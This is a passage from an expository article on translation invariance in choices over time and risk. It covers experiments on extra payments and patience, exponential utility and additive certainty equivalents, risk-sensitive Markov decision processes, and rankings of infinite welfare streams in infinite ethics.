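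People may instead like sequences that improve. Suppose a person values a single reward on its own, but adds a bonus to a sequence of two payments, proportional to the last payment minus the first. An early payment of c then earns a bonus proportional to 210 − c in the sooner option and 250 − c in the later one. The later option gains more, by an amount that doesn't depend on c, which explains why an early loss increases willingness to wait as much as an early gain, and why the size of the payment doesn't matter. But if the payment comes after both reward dates, the bonuses are proportional to c − 210 and c − 250, so the person should become less willing to wait, whereas Sun and Jiang found that people became more willing.

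An immediate payment might also change how people judge delays. Without one, someone choosing between rewards in 7 and 10 weeks may think of the second as 3 weeks later. An immediate payment may make them count both delays from today, and 10 weeks is only about 1.4 times as long as 7. This predicts more patience after an immediate gain or loss, but no change when the extra payment comes between or after the rewards. Sun and Jiang therefore prefer another explanation, that any extra payment draws attention to money and away from time. This fits all their results, but they acknowledge they did not measure attention directly.

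*Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (Wang, 2026) gives a formula for attention. In the model, people divide a fixed amount of attention among the dates of a stream, up to its last reward, and larger rewards attract more of it. The weight on a date whose reward has utility x is proportional to d·e^(x/λ), and the weights sum to 1. d is the weight the date would have before the person knew the rewards, and λ reflects how hard it is to shift attention. Wang cites the experiments of Urminsky and Kivetz without deriving their result, but the formula can produce it.

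- A reward with utility 2 on date 1 shares attention with one empty date, so its value is 2e²/(1 + e²) = 1.76. A reward with utility 2.9 on date 12 shares attention with twelve empty dates and is worth 1.75. The person takes the sooner reward.
- An extra payment with utility 0.5 on date 0 draws attention away from both rewards, but more from the sooner one. The options are now worth 1.73 and 1.74, so the person waits.
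- If the extra payment has utility 3 instead, the options are worth 2.73 and 2.29, and the person takes the sooner one again.
- An extra payment with utility 0.5 on date 13 lowers the sooner option to 0.74 and the later one only to 1.68, because the sooner option now stretches over fourteen dates instead of two.

The model therefore predicts that size matters and that late payments can have much larger effects than early ones. It makes no prediction about losses, because it covers only non-negative rewards. It assigns the same value to £10 now and to £10 in each of three months, unless people attend to some dates after the last reward, as Wang suggests they do.

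The table compares these predictions with the experiments. "More" means that people become more willing to wait.

| Explanation | Small early gain | Early loss | Payment between the rewards | Payment after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing total receipts | less | more | less for gains, more for losses | less for gains, more for losses |
| Satisfying the desire for money now | more | less | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |
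| Preference for improvement | more | more | more | less |
| Counting delays from today | more | more | no change | no change |
| Attention drawn to money | more | more | more | more |
| Attention spread over dates, as in the example | more | no prediction | more for gains | more for gains |
| Result in the experiments | more | more | more | more |

People choosing between $10 today and $30 in two months become less willing to wait when both options include another $1,000 today. This is a problem for the idea that any extra payment draws attention to money. One explanation is that people compare totals, since $1,030 is only 2% more than $1,010. Wang's model can also explain the result.

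In another family of models, people weigh each option's total utility against its average delay, with each payment's delay weighted by its utility. If utility is proportional to money, adding $50 in three days to $900 in a year lowers the average delay from 52 weeks to about 49, while the sooner option's delay hardly changes. The difference in total money stays at $600, so waiting becomes more attractive. Adding $200 instead would lower the average to about 43 weeks and should have a larger effect. In a test with 349 people, both the size and the date of the extra payment mattered, contrary to the earlier result on size. *The unified tradeoff model* (Scholten, Walters and colleagues, 2024) adds a "time bias" to this approach and tests it in five studies, one of which includes sequences of payments.

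### What people do and what they ought to do

The reversals may depend on how researchers ask the question. Sun and Jiang discuss a conflicting result by Kirby (2006), who used real rewards and asked people what each was worth to them now. People valued a sequence at approximately the sum of the values they gave its parts, as translation invariance predicts. Sun and Jiang suggest that stating a value encourages people to discount each reward separately, while choosing between two options encourages shortcuts.

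Even if the reversals also occur with real money, they don't show that translation invariance is a bad rule for a rational agent. Most adults will receive far more than $50 in the coming year whichever option they choose. A person who took that money into account would hardly notice another $50, however quickly the value of money falls, so the effect probably comes from listing the payment as part of each option.

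The same habits of thought can lead to choices that almost nobody would defend. Sun and Jiang describe an experiment by Scholten and Read (2014) in which 73% of people chose £75 today over £100 in a year. When the first option also included £5 in a year, only 44% chose it. An extra £5 is no reason to turn an option down, and people would probably see this if they compared the two versions side by side. In the dinner example, however, a person who sees both pairs of plans may still want to space out the treats. Whether that preference is reasonable depends on the arguments about smoothing in the previous section, not on how many people share it.

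### Measuring discount rates

Violations of translation invariance also make it hard to measure how patient people are. Suppose an experimenter finds the amount now that a person likes as much as 10 next year. If the person ranks streams by a weighted sum, the experimenter can divide this amount by 10 to get the discount factor, without knowing the person's other income.

The answer for the square-root agent depends on that income. In the table, the agent always has a discount factor of 0.9, spends its income in the year it arrives, and takes that income into account when choosing.

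| Other income this year | Other income next year | Amount now equal to 10 next year | Discount factor the experimenter infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 400 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 100 | 17.8 | 1.78 |

The agent in the third row could be a student about to start a well-paid job. It wants money now mainly because it is poorer now, which makes it seem very impatient. Offering smaller amounts doesn't remove the error, because before discounting, an extra unit this year is still worth twice as much to this agent as one next year.

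Asking people about their income helps only if the experimenter also knows how much of that income they consider when they choose. If the agent ignored its income, the experimenter would infer 0.81 in every row.

Extra payments that the experimenter does mention can also change the estimated discount rate. Someone who takes $300 in a week instead of $900 in a year turns down a return of about 200%. In the first experiment by Urminsky and Kivetz, 62% of people chose the $300 without the extra $50, and 48% chose it with the extra $50. A researcher would conclude that the typical person discounts money by more than 200% a year using the first version, but by less using the second.

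## When the common stream is random

People rarely know exactly what else they will receive. A farmer deciding whether to plant a new crop also expects income from the old ones, but that income depends on the weather, and the new crop's yield may too. Before applying translation invariance to such a choice, we have to say which random additions it covers.

To keep the examples short, most rewards in this section arrive on a single date. A random reward X pays an amount that depends on how events turn out, and X + Z pays the sum of X and Z in every case. The condition then has three versions:

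- *Sure additions.* X is at least as good as Y exactly when X + c is at least as good as Y + c, for every fixed amount c.
- *Independent additions.* The same holds for every random Z that is independent of X and Y, so that learning Z would tell the agent nothing about them.
- *All additions.* The same holds for every random Z, including one that depends on the same events as X or Y.

A fixed amount is independent of everything, so the third version implies the second and the second implies the first.

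An agent that ranks gambles by the expected square root of the reward violates even the first version. It values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 5 and a sure 30 at 5.48, so it chooses the sure 30. If 300 is added to both options, it values the gamble at 18.66 and the sure amount at 18.17, so it chooses the gamble.

### A common gamble that hedges one option

Suppose a fair coin decides the rewards. X pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, while Y pays 10 on tails and nothing on heads. An agent that cares only about amounts and their probabilities finds X and Y equally good. Now add to both a reward Z that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. X + Z pays 20 on heads and nothing on tails, but Y + Z pays 10 either way.

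The third version requires the agent to stay indifferent, and so to value an even chance of 20 or nothing the same as a sure 10. A risk-averse agent would prefer the sure 10. Y gives a reward exactly when Z doesn't, so adding Z to Y removes the risk, while adding Z to X doubles it.

The third version rules out risk aversion for other gambles too. Let C(X) be the certainty equivalent of X, the sure amount that the agent finds as good as X. As in Chambers and Echenique's proof for endless streams, replacing X and then Z by their equivalents gives C(X + Z) = C(X) + C(Z). Suppose a gamble pays 0, 3 or 12 in three equally likely cases. Rotating the amounts among the cases gives two more gambles with the same probabilities, and so the same certainty equivalent. Together the three gambles pay 15 in every case, so each has a certainty equivalent of 5, which is its average payoff. The same argument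 works for any number of equally likely cases, and monotonicity extends it to other probabilities. The agent must therefore be risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks gambles by their expected reward.

An agent can avoid this conclusion if it cares about which event brings the money as well as how likely the event is. Suppose it values each unit paid on heads at 0.4 and each unit paid on tails at 0.6. Then X is worth 4 and Y is worth 6, and adding Z raises both by 4. The agent satisfies the third version, but it chooses as a risk-neutral agent would if it thought tails more likely. Such weights make sense for an investor who can buy and sell bets on the coin at those prices, just as the market interest rate can determine the weights on dates.

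### Does discounting imply risk neutrality?

The weighted-sum theorem gives each date one weight. If we apply its axioms to random streams with finitely many equally likely cases, they give one weight to each combination of a date and a case. An agent that cares only about amounts and probabilities must weight all the cases equally, so it ranks streams by the expected value of their weighted sum. In this sense, the axioms that lead to discounting also lead to risk neutrality.

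But this argument applies the axioms to random streams, including streams that hedge one another. If the axioms cover only sure streams, they don't constrain an agent's attitude to risk. An agent may rank sure streams by their discounted sum and still dislike uncertainty about that sum.

Alexander and Sobel (2024) study what four axioms imply about a ranking on a real vector space, such as a space of random streams. Three are standard and require the ranking to be complete and transitive, to be continuous, and not to treat everything as equally good. The fourth, "decomposition", is the key one. Together, the axioms imply a utility function that works in two steps. A linear function turns each vector into a number, and a weakly monotonic function, which may have flat stretches but never changes direction, turns that number into a utility. This utility can be linear exactly when the converse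 of decomposition also holds. Alexander and Sobel conclude that without the converse, preferences can be consistent with discounting but not risk-neutral.

One direction can hold without the other. An example is the agent from the first section, if it now cares about its expected total reward only up to 10. For this agent, if X − Y is at least as good as nothing, then X is at least as good as Y. The converse fails because the agent is indifferent between totals of 11 and 12, although losing 1 is worse than nothing.

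This agent is not quite risk-neutral. It is indifferent between a sure 10 and an even chance of 30 or nothing, which has an expected value of 15. Yet it never strictly prefers the option with the lower expected reward, because it averages first and then applies the flat function. To prefer a sure 9 to an even chance of 20 or nothing, an agent has to reverse these steps, applying a curved function to each possible total and then averaging. Such an agent can be risk-averse, but it violates the third version in the coin example.

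### Hedges on different dates

A common payment can also hedge an option if it arrives on a different date. In *Time discounting under uncertainty*, Bastianello and Faro (2020) describe a firm choosing between solar and carbon technology before an election. Solar brings a subsidy of 10 next year if the Democrats win, and carbon brings the same subsidy if the Republicans win. The manager thinks both results are equally likely and is indifferent between the two technologies.

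Then the government postpones both subsidies by a year, and the Republicans promise a tax cut worth 7 next year if they win. The firm gets the tax cut whichever technology it chooses. With solar, it now receives 10 if the Democrats win and 7 if the Republicans do. With carbon, it receives nothing or 17. A cautious manager may now prefer solar.

Bastianello and Faro's "Strong Stationarity" axiom rules out this change. If an agent is indifferent between two streams, it must remain indifferent when the same random income is inserted into both at some date and everything from that date onwards is delayed by one period. Together with their other axioms, this characterises discounted expected utility, which sums the expected utility of each date's reward after discounting. The utility function may be curved, so the agent can dislike risk on each date, but the agent doesn't care whether good luck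 on one date comes with good or bad luck on another.

Such an agent's preference therefore depends on when the common payment arrives. Suppose its utility is the sum of the square roots of each date's reward. If Z arrives on the same date as X and Y, then X + Z has expected utility ½√20 ≈ 2.24 and Y + Z has expected utility √10 ≈ 3.16. If Z arrives on an earlier date, it adds the same expected utility to both options, so the agent remains indifferent between them.

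To allow hedging across dates, Bastianello and Faro restrict stationarity to inserted incomes that move in the same direction as every later reward in both streams. The tax cut doesn't qualify, because it is high when the solar subsidy is low. The weaker axiom allows the manager to give events weights that don't add up to 1. Suppose each election result gets a weight of 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 goes to whichever result is worse for the firm. With no discounting and linear utility, both technologies are initially worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. With the tax cut, solar is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 and carbon 0.4 × 17 = 6.8.

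Wakker (2026) traces debates about hedging and about correlation over time to a common cause, the "monotonicity problem". In the version with dates, an agent can judge the streams date by date or case by case. Improving what happens on one date, or in one case, while leaving the rest unchanged should presumably improve the stream. Each requirement seems harmless, but together they rule out the compromises that behavioural theories use when only time or only risk is involved.

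### Exponential utility

The first two versions do allow risk aversion. An agent with exponential utility ranks random rewards by the expected value of −e^(−aX), where the positive number a measures its risk aversion. The certainty equivalent of X is then

C_a(X) = −(1/a) log E[e^(−aX)],

where E stands for the expected value. With a = 0.1, an even chance of 10 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of 3.80, although its expected value is 5.

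If X and Z are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so

E[e^(−a(X + Z))] = E[e^(−aX)] · E[e^(−aZ)].

Taking logarithms and dividing by −a gives C_a(X + Z) = C_a(X) + C_a(Z). Adding an independent Z therefore raises the certainty equivalents of both options by C_a(Z), so it cannot change which is higher.

Without independence, the first step fails. Two bets on separate coin tosses, each for 10 or nothing, have a combined certainty equivalent of 7.60. If both bets are on heads in a single toss, it is 5.66. If one is on heads and the other on tails, the agent gets 10 for certain.

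Insurance shows why the difference matters. Suppose an agent with a = 0.03 owns a house worth 100, which has a 1% chance of burning down. A policy that costs 2 would cover the full loss. The uninsured house has a certainty equivalent of 94.2, and the insured one is worth 98, so the agent buys the policy. It would reject a policy at the same price that pays 100 if an equally risky house on another continent burns down, because that bet is worth only 0.32 to it. Under the third version, the agent would have to make the same decision about both policies, since they have the same price and the same probability of paying 100.

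Under expected utility, no other curved function satisfies even the first version. If adding c to every reward never changes a preference between gambles, then u(x + c) must represent the same preferences as u(x). This requires u(x + c) = k·u(x) + m, where k is positive and k and m may depend on c but not on x. Differentiating gives u′(x + c) = k·u′(x), so adding c to x multiplies the slope by the same factor at every x. The slope is then either constant or exponential in x, so u is either linear or exponential. For an expected-utility agent, the first and second versions are therefore equivalent.

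Exponential utility has implausible consequences when the stakes vary widely. If an agent turns down an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100, its risk aversion a must be at least about 0.0009. It must also turn down an even chance of losing 800 or winning any amount, even a billion. The chance of losing 800 already contributes more than 1 to the expected value of e^(−aX), so no gain can bring that expected value down to 1, its value if the agent declines. The agent would still turn down the second gamble if it were richer, because wealth makes no difference to its choices.

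### Beyond expected utility

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, find all the ways to assign certainty equivalents that add up over independent gambles, whether or not they come from expected utility. They consider rules Φ that give each bounded random reward a number depending only on its probabilities, with Φ(c) = c for a sure amount c. The rule must satisfy two further conditions:

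- If X gives at least as high a chance as Y of reaching every level of reward, then Φ(X) is at least Φ(Y).
- If X and Z are independent, then Φ(X + Z) = Φ(X) + Φ(Z).

They prove that every such rule is a weighted average of the certainty equivalents C_a, with fixed weights on the values of a. Negative values of a, which make the agent seek risk, may also receive weight. So may the limiting cases: the expected reward at a = 0, the lowest possible reward as a goes to infinity, and the highest as a goes to minus infinity.

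An agent of this kind can buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Suppose it gives equal weight to a = 0.03 and a = −0.03. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100 has certainty equivalents of 0.32 and 5.82, so the agent will pay up to their average, 3.07, which is about three times the ticket's expected value. By symmetry, it will also pay up to 3.07 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 100. Neither decision depends on its wealth or on any independent risk it already faces. The agent belongs to a two-parameter family, which Mu and colleagues characterize by adding "betweenness", an axiom that is weaker than independence and requires a probability mixture of two gambles to rank between them.

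The theorem depends on which background risks we allow. If they include thick-tailed risks, whose extreme outcomes are not rare enough for E[e^(−aX)] to be finite, only the expected reward remains additive. Mu and colleagues report this result from earlier work by three of them. Someone who wants to ignore every independent risk therefore has to be risk-neutral.

An independent addition consists of a sure amount, equal to its average, and a remainder that averages zero. Under expected utility, if adding either part never changes a preference, adding the other never does either. This is not true in general, and Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) show in a draft of the same paper that neither property implies the other. For example, *conditional value-at-risk*, which banks and insurers use, measures only the average result in the worst cases. *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*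 (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2024) includes it in a family of measures that all rise one for one with a sure addition. A sure addition therefore never changes how it ranks two options, but an addition that averages zero can.

An agent that ranks gambles by the average of the worst half of cases prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 10 or nothing, whose worst half averages 0. Adding the same independent coin toss, which wins or loses 5, to both options reverses this preference. The sure 1 becomes an even chance of 6 or −4, so its worst half averages −4. The gamble becomes −5 with probability ¼, 5 with probability ½ and 15 with probability ¼, so its worst half still averages 0.

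| Ranking by | Sure additions | Independent additions | All additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | no |
| Weighted average of certainty equivalents C_a | yes | yes | only if all the weight is on a = 0 |
| Average of the worst half | yes | no | no |
| Expected square root | no | no | no |

### Gambles judged one at a time

An agent that violates the first version may choose a dominated combination if it judges each gamble separately, as Rabin and Weizsäcker showed. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a well-known pair of decisions that has this effect:

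- The first is between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000.
- The second is between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Many people take the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

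An agent whose certainty equivalents rise one for one with sure amounts cannot make both of these choices. A 75% chance of losing $1,000 is the same as a sure loss of $1,000 plus a 25% chance of winning $1,000. So the agent takes the gamble in the second decision only if a 25% chance of winning $1,000 is worth at least $250 to it, but it takes the sure gain in the first only if that chance is worth at most $240.

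Mu and colleagues prove a stronger result for organisations. If several employees choose independently, their combined choices are guaranteed never to be dominated if and only if they all use the same additive rule Φ. Suppose instead that two employees use different additive rules, one with exponential utility with a = 0.1 and the other risk-neutral. The first will sell an even chance of 10 or nothing for 4, because it is worth 3.80 to them, and the second will pay 4.90 for an equivalent gamble. The organisation ends up with the same chances as before and 0.90 less.

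This protection does not cover gambles that depend on the same events. Suppose one department already holds Z, which pays 10 on heads, and another chooses between Y, which pays 10 on tails, and an improved X, which pays 10.10 on heads. Judged separately, X is better than Y. But X combined with Z gives the organisation an even chance of 20.10 or nothing, while Y combined with Z gives it a sure 10. Neither department can see this without knowing what the other holds.

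### Repeated decisions

In a long task, the rewards an agent has already received add the same fixed amount to each of its remaining options. An agent with exponential utility can therefore ignore them, but the square-root agent can't. Before it has collected anything, it prefers a sure 3 to an even chance of 10 or nothing, because the gamble has a certainty equivalent of 2.5. Once it has collected 300, the gamble adds 4.98 to the agent's certainty equivalent, so it prefers the gamble. We can plan for such an agent by including the running total in its state. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* shows that an ordinary decision process with an extended set of states can optimise a certainty equivalent of the total or discounted cost.

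Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced exponential utility to Markov decision processes in 1972. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe this as the first work on risk-sensitive versions of these problems. For small a, the certainty equivalent is approximately the mean of the total reward minus a/2 times its variance. For the even chance of 10 or nothing with a = 0.1, this gives 5 − 0.05 × 25 = 3.75, close to the exact 3.80.

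Discounting complicates this. Suppose the agent applies exponential utility, with risk aversion a, to the discounted sum of its rewards, with discount factor δ = 0.9. On every date it chooses between a sure 4 and a new, independent coin toss for 10 or nothing. The sum multiplies a reward on date t by δ^(t−1), so the agent treats that reward as if its risk aversion were aδ^(t−1).

| Date | Risk aversion that applies | Certainty equivalent of the gamble, on that date | Choice |
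|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.80 | sure 4 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 3.91 | sure 4 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 4.01 | gamble |
| 4 | 0.0729 | 4.11 | gamble |

The agent becomes willing to gamble from date 3 onward, although it faces the same choice on every date. This happens because discounting makes later gambles smaller as valued at date 1, and an agent with exponential utility is closer to risk-neutral about small gambles. A risk-neutral agent would use the same rule on every date.

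Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, prove that with finitely many situations and actions, such an agent has an optimal policy that uses the same rule on every date after a finite number of steps. An earlier paper had stated this result, but they found parts of its proof hard to verify. They also show that if risk aversion is low enough, a single rule is optimal from the start. In the example, this happens when a is about 0.082 or less, because the agent then gambles on every date. For higher risk aversion, the changing policy makes solutions harder to compute. According to Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, existing methods typically convert the problem into a risk-neutral one with a continuous range of states,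 and then approximate that.

The agent also has to remember when it started. If it treats each new date as date 1, it applies a risk aversion of 0.1 again and takes the sure 4, although it had planned to gamble from date 3 onwards. The present-biased agent in the second section abandons its plan in the same way.

An agent can avoid this by applying the certainty equivalent one step at a time. On each date, it adds its current reward to the discounted certainty equivalent of its position on the next date, always using the same a. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz review both this recursive method and the one that applies a certainty equivalent to the whole sum. In the example, the recursive agent takes the sure 4 every time and has no reason to change its plans.

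But the recursive agent cares about when it learns the result of a gamble, even if it can't use the information. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it receives 10 or nothing on date 3, with a = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. If the toss happens just before date 3, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.80 = 3.08 on date 1. If it happens just before date 2, the gamble is worth either 9 or nothing on date 2. The certainty equivalent of that is 3.52, so the gamble is worth 0.9 × 3.52 = 3.17 on date 1. The agent would give up as much as 0.09 of reward for the earlier toss, while an agent that applies exponential utility to the whole discounted sum would give up nothing.

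## Endless streams whose locations have no order

Discounting can give an endless stream a finite value because distant dates get very little weight. If the rewards go to infinitely many people instead, there is no natural order that makes some of them more distant than others. Positive weights with a finite sum would favour some people only because of how they were numbered, while equal weights make many totals infinite. But under translation invariance, a preference between two streams depends only on their difference, which can have a finite total even when neither stream does.

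### Totals that are infinite or don't exist

Suppose infinitely many people each have a welfare of 2 in one world, and the same people each have 1 in another. The first world seems better, but both totals are infinite, so comparing totals cannot show this.

Other streams have no total when their locations have no order. The series 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + … approaches about 0.307. Lauwers and Vallentyne point out that the sum grows without limit if the same numbers are added in another order, (1/2 + 1/4) − 1/3 + (1/6 + 1/8 + 1/10) − 1/5 + …. If the locations are dates, we can add the numbers in date order, but people have no natural order to follow.

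For people, a finite total exists only if adding in every order gives the same finite result. Under Lauwers and Vallentyne's principle *Sum*, if two worlds both have finite totals, the first is at least as good as the second exactly when its total is at least as high. So (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), with a total of 1, is better than (0.9, 0, 0, …).

Translation invariance extends these verdicts to worlds without finite totals. Sum does not rank (2, 1, 1, 1, …) against (1, 1, 1, 1, …), but it ranks their difference, (1, 0, 0, 0, …), above the zero stream, so the first world is better. The same method shows that (0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …) are equally good, because their difference, (−1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), has a total of zero.

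### The infinite team

In *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds* (2000), Hamkins and Montero criticise a principle for contradicting the idea that adding utility makes a world better. But in *With infinite utility, more needn't be better* (2000), they argue that raising everyone's welfare can leave a world no better. Their example is a soccer team with infinitely many players, whose talent levels cover every integer. A trainer offers to raise every player's talent by one unit.

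| Position | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, before training | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| Team A′, after training | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Hamkins and Montero think the training achieves nothing, because the team has exactly one player at each level before and after. Under their principle, *Isomorphism*, any two worlds with the same pattern of value are equally good. If the locations have no structure, two worlds have the same pattern when we can pair off their locations so that each location has the same value as its partner.

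Lauwers and Vallentyne first ask what the locations are. If each player improves by one unit and then takes the position of the player who used to be one unit better, every position has the same talent as before. Lauwers and Vallentyne agree with Hamkins and Montero that the team is then no better, but disagree with them about the case in which every position improves.

Their own argument starts with a team of beginners, B, and improves it in stages.

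| Team | Talent at position 0 | Talent at every other position |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 |
| B′ | 1 | 0 |
| B″ | 1 | 1 |
| B* | 2 | 1 |
| B** | 2 | 2 |

1. The trainer improves only position 0. The total rises from 0 to 1, so by Sum, B′ is better than B.
2. The trainer then improves every other position. *Loose Pareto* says that a world with at least as much value at every location is at least as good, so B″ is at least as good as B′.
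3. By transitivity, B″ is better than B.
4. The trainer repeats both stages. Sum cannot compare B* with B″, because both totals are infinite. But B* − B″ is the same stream as B′ − B, so translation invariance makes B* better than B″. By Loose Pareto and transitivity, B** is better than B″ too.
5. The difference between A′ and A is 1 at every position, the same as the difference between B″ and B. By translation invariance, A′ is better than A.

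Hamkins and Montero accept Sum, Loose Pareto and transitivity, so they have to reject translation invariance.

The same reasoning gives strong Pareto. Suppose u is nowhere lower than v and is higher at some location. Let w be the stream that equals u − v at that location and 0 everywhere else. By Sum, w is better than the zero stream, and by Loose Pareto, u − v is at least as good as w. So u − v is better than the zero stream, and therefore u is better than v.

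Sameness of pattern and translation invariance also conflict with Sum, even without Loose Pareto. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so they have the same pattern and must be equally good. Translation invariance then implies that their difference, a gain of 1 for one person, is exactly as good as no gain, which contradicts Sum.

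### Total gains and total losses

Lauwers and Vallentyne's four principles together yield a rule for comparing u with v. Let G be the sum of the gains in u − v and L the sum of the losses, counted as a positive number.

- If G and L are both finite, u is at least as good as v exactly when G is at least L.
- If only G is infinite, u is better.
- If only L is infinite, v is better.
- If both are infinite, the rule gives no verdict.

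These principles imply that infinite gains outweigh a finite loss. Suppose a policy lowers one person's reward by 10 and raises everyone else's by 1. By translation invariance, we can add 10 to that person's reward both with and without the policy, so the policy is an improvement if (0, 1, 1, 1, …) is better than (10, 0, 0, 0, …). Sum implies that the second stream is exactly as good as one that gives 0.5 to each of twenty other people and nothing to anyone else. Strong Pareto ranks (0, 1, 1, 1, …) above that stream, so the policy is an improvement. It would still be an improvement if the loss were a trillion and each gain a thousandth. This may seem harsh on the one person, but an additive theory already implies the same when the number of people who gain is finite and large enough.

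If total gains and total losses are both infinite, comparing streams by a running total can give different results depending on how we number the people. For example, the stream (1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, …) has the running total 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, …, which is always positive, so the stream looks better than nothing. If we list the same people as (−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, …), the running total is always negative. Without a natural order, we have no reason to prefer either list. If we accept only the verdicts that hold under every numbering, we get back the gains-and-losses rule. When the locations are dates, their order can settle some of the remaining cases.

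If gains and losses are both infinite, the four principles do not determine whether u or v ranks higher. Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that some complete rankings satisfying all four principles put u above v and others put v above u. Each such ranking depends on an arbitrary numbering of the locations and on an ultrafilter, a mathematical device for choosing which running totals count. The proof that suitable ultrafilters exist uses the axiom of choice and does not show how to construct one.

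Lauwers and Vallentyne go further and suggest that no correct ranking would compare such pairs. They derive this from an additional principle. If one world is better than another, it should remain better after any number of transfers from people above zero to people below zero, as long as nobody crosses zero.

Goodman and Lederman show that this principle contradicts the ranking it was meant to support. Suppose that in one world infinitely many people have 2 and infinitely many others have −2. This is better than a second world in which the first group has only 1 and the other group still has −2. Transfers can bring everyone in the first world to 0, so the principle implies that this zero stream is better than the second world. But moving from the second world to the zero stream takes 1 from infinitely many people and gives 2 to infinitely many others, so the ranking does not order the two.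 Goodman and Lederman repair the derivation by restricting the principle to comparisons with the zero stream, but they see no reason to accept the restricted principle unless one already assumes the ranking.

### The same rearrangement of both options

Impartiality between people doesn't require us to rank streams with the same pattern as equally good. Goodman and Lederman assume only *permutation invariance*, which says that u is at least as good as v exactly when the same holds after we rearrange both streams in the same way. The rule that compares two streams person by person satisfies it, because the comparison doesn't depend on how people are numbered. That rule ranks (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), even though the two have the same pattern.

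Permutation invariance is thus compatible with strong Pareto, but the two together rule out a complete ranking. Subtracting (0, 1, 0, 1, …) from (1, 0, 1, 0, …) gives d = (1, −1, 1, −1, …).

1. Suppose d is better than the zero stream. If every odd-numbered person swaps rewards with the next person, d becomes −d and the zero stream stays the same, so −d is better than the zero stream too. But adding −d to both sides of the original comparison makes the zero stream better than −d, a contradiction. The same argument excludes the possibility that d is worse than the zero stream.
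2. Suppose instead that d is exactly as good as the zero stream. Raise one of its −1s to +1 and call the result e. Since e still has infinitely many entries of each kind, it is a rearrangement of d, so it is also exactly as good as the zero stream, and therefore as good as d. But e is higher than d for one person and lower for nobody, so strong Pareto makes it better.

The ranking therefore cannot compare d with the zero stream, so by translation invariance it cannot compare the two original streams with each other.

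Giving up translation invariance would not avoid this result. Goodman and Lederman present a proof that doesn't use it, which they credit to Askell's 2018 dissertation, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*. Let u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and v = (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Swapping positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns each stream into the other, so neither can be better. If they were equally good, v would be better than u⁻, a copy of u in which one person with 1 drops to 0. But v and u⁻ each give 1 to infinitely many people, with no overlap, so some rearrangement exchanges them, and u⁻ would also have to be better than v, which is a contradiction.

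Complete rankings are possible if impartiality covers only finite rearrangements. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) proves that some complete and transitive rankings satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity and strictly rank almost all pairs of streams. But all such rankings violate permutation invariance, so rearranging both streams in the same way changes how they rank some pairs.

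Incompleteness can be hard to accept when one option seems to help far more people. Lauwers considers a stream in which 99 of every 100 locations have 1 and the rest have 0, and another in which only 1 of every 100 has 1. Under sameness of pattern, the two are equally good. Under the gains-and-losses rule, the ranking depends on which locations have 1. If every location with 1 in the second stream also has 1 in the first, the first is better. If the locations with 1 in the second stream are exactly those with 0 in the first, gains and losses are both infinite and the two streams are unranked.

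A defender of permutation invariance can reply that "99 of every 100" depends on how we group the people. We could regroup the same people so that only 1 in every 100 has a reward in the first stream. This reply fails if the groups are real, such as generations or cities, but then the locations have a structure that the rearrangements should preserve.

### How much a ranking can compare

The gains-and-losses rule leaves many pairs unranked. Goodman and Lederman prove that, when each stream takes only finitely many values, no ranking can compare more pairs and still satisfy strong Pareto, permutation invariance and Quasi-Independence, the axiom about mixing both options with the same stream. The gains-and-losses ranking is the *largest* that satisfies these axioms, meaning that whenever any other such ranking makes u at least as good as v, so does this one.

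The reason depends on translation invariance, which follows from Quasi-Independence for these streams. Consider a change that gives 9 to some people and takes 1 from everyone else, where both groups are infinite. Suppose this change is at least as good as nothing. By permutation invariance, so is every rearrangement of it. Now add eleven rearranged copies, chosen so that nobody gains more than once. By translation invariance, the sum is also at least as good as nothing. But each person gains 9 at most once and loses 1 at least ten times, so everyone ends up worse off and the sum is worse than nothing, which is a contradiction.

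In general, a change that takes only finitely many values has a largest gain and a smallest loss, so with enough copies this argument excludes any change that harms infinitely many people. If a change affects only finitely many people, we can add up all its rearrangements among them. Each person then receives the same amount, so the change can be at least as good as no change only if its total isn't negative. The remaining changes harm finitely many people and benefit infinitely many, and they are already acceptable under the gains-and-losses rule.

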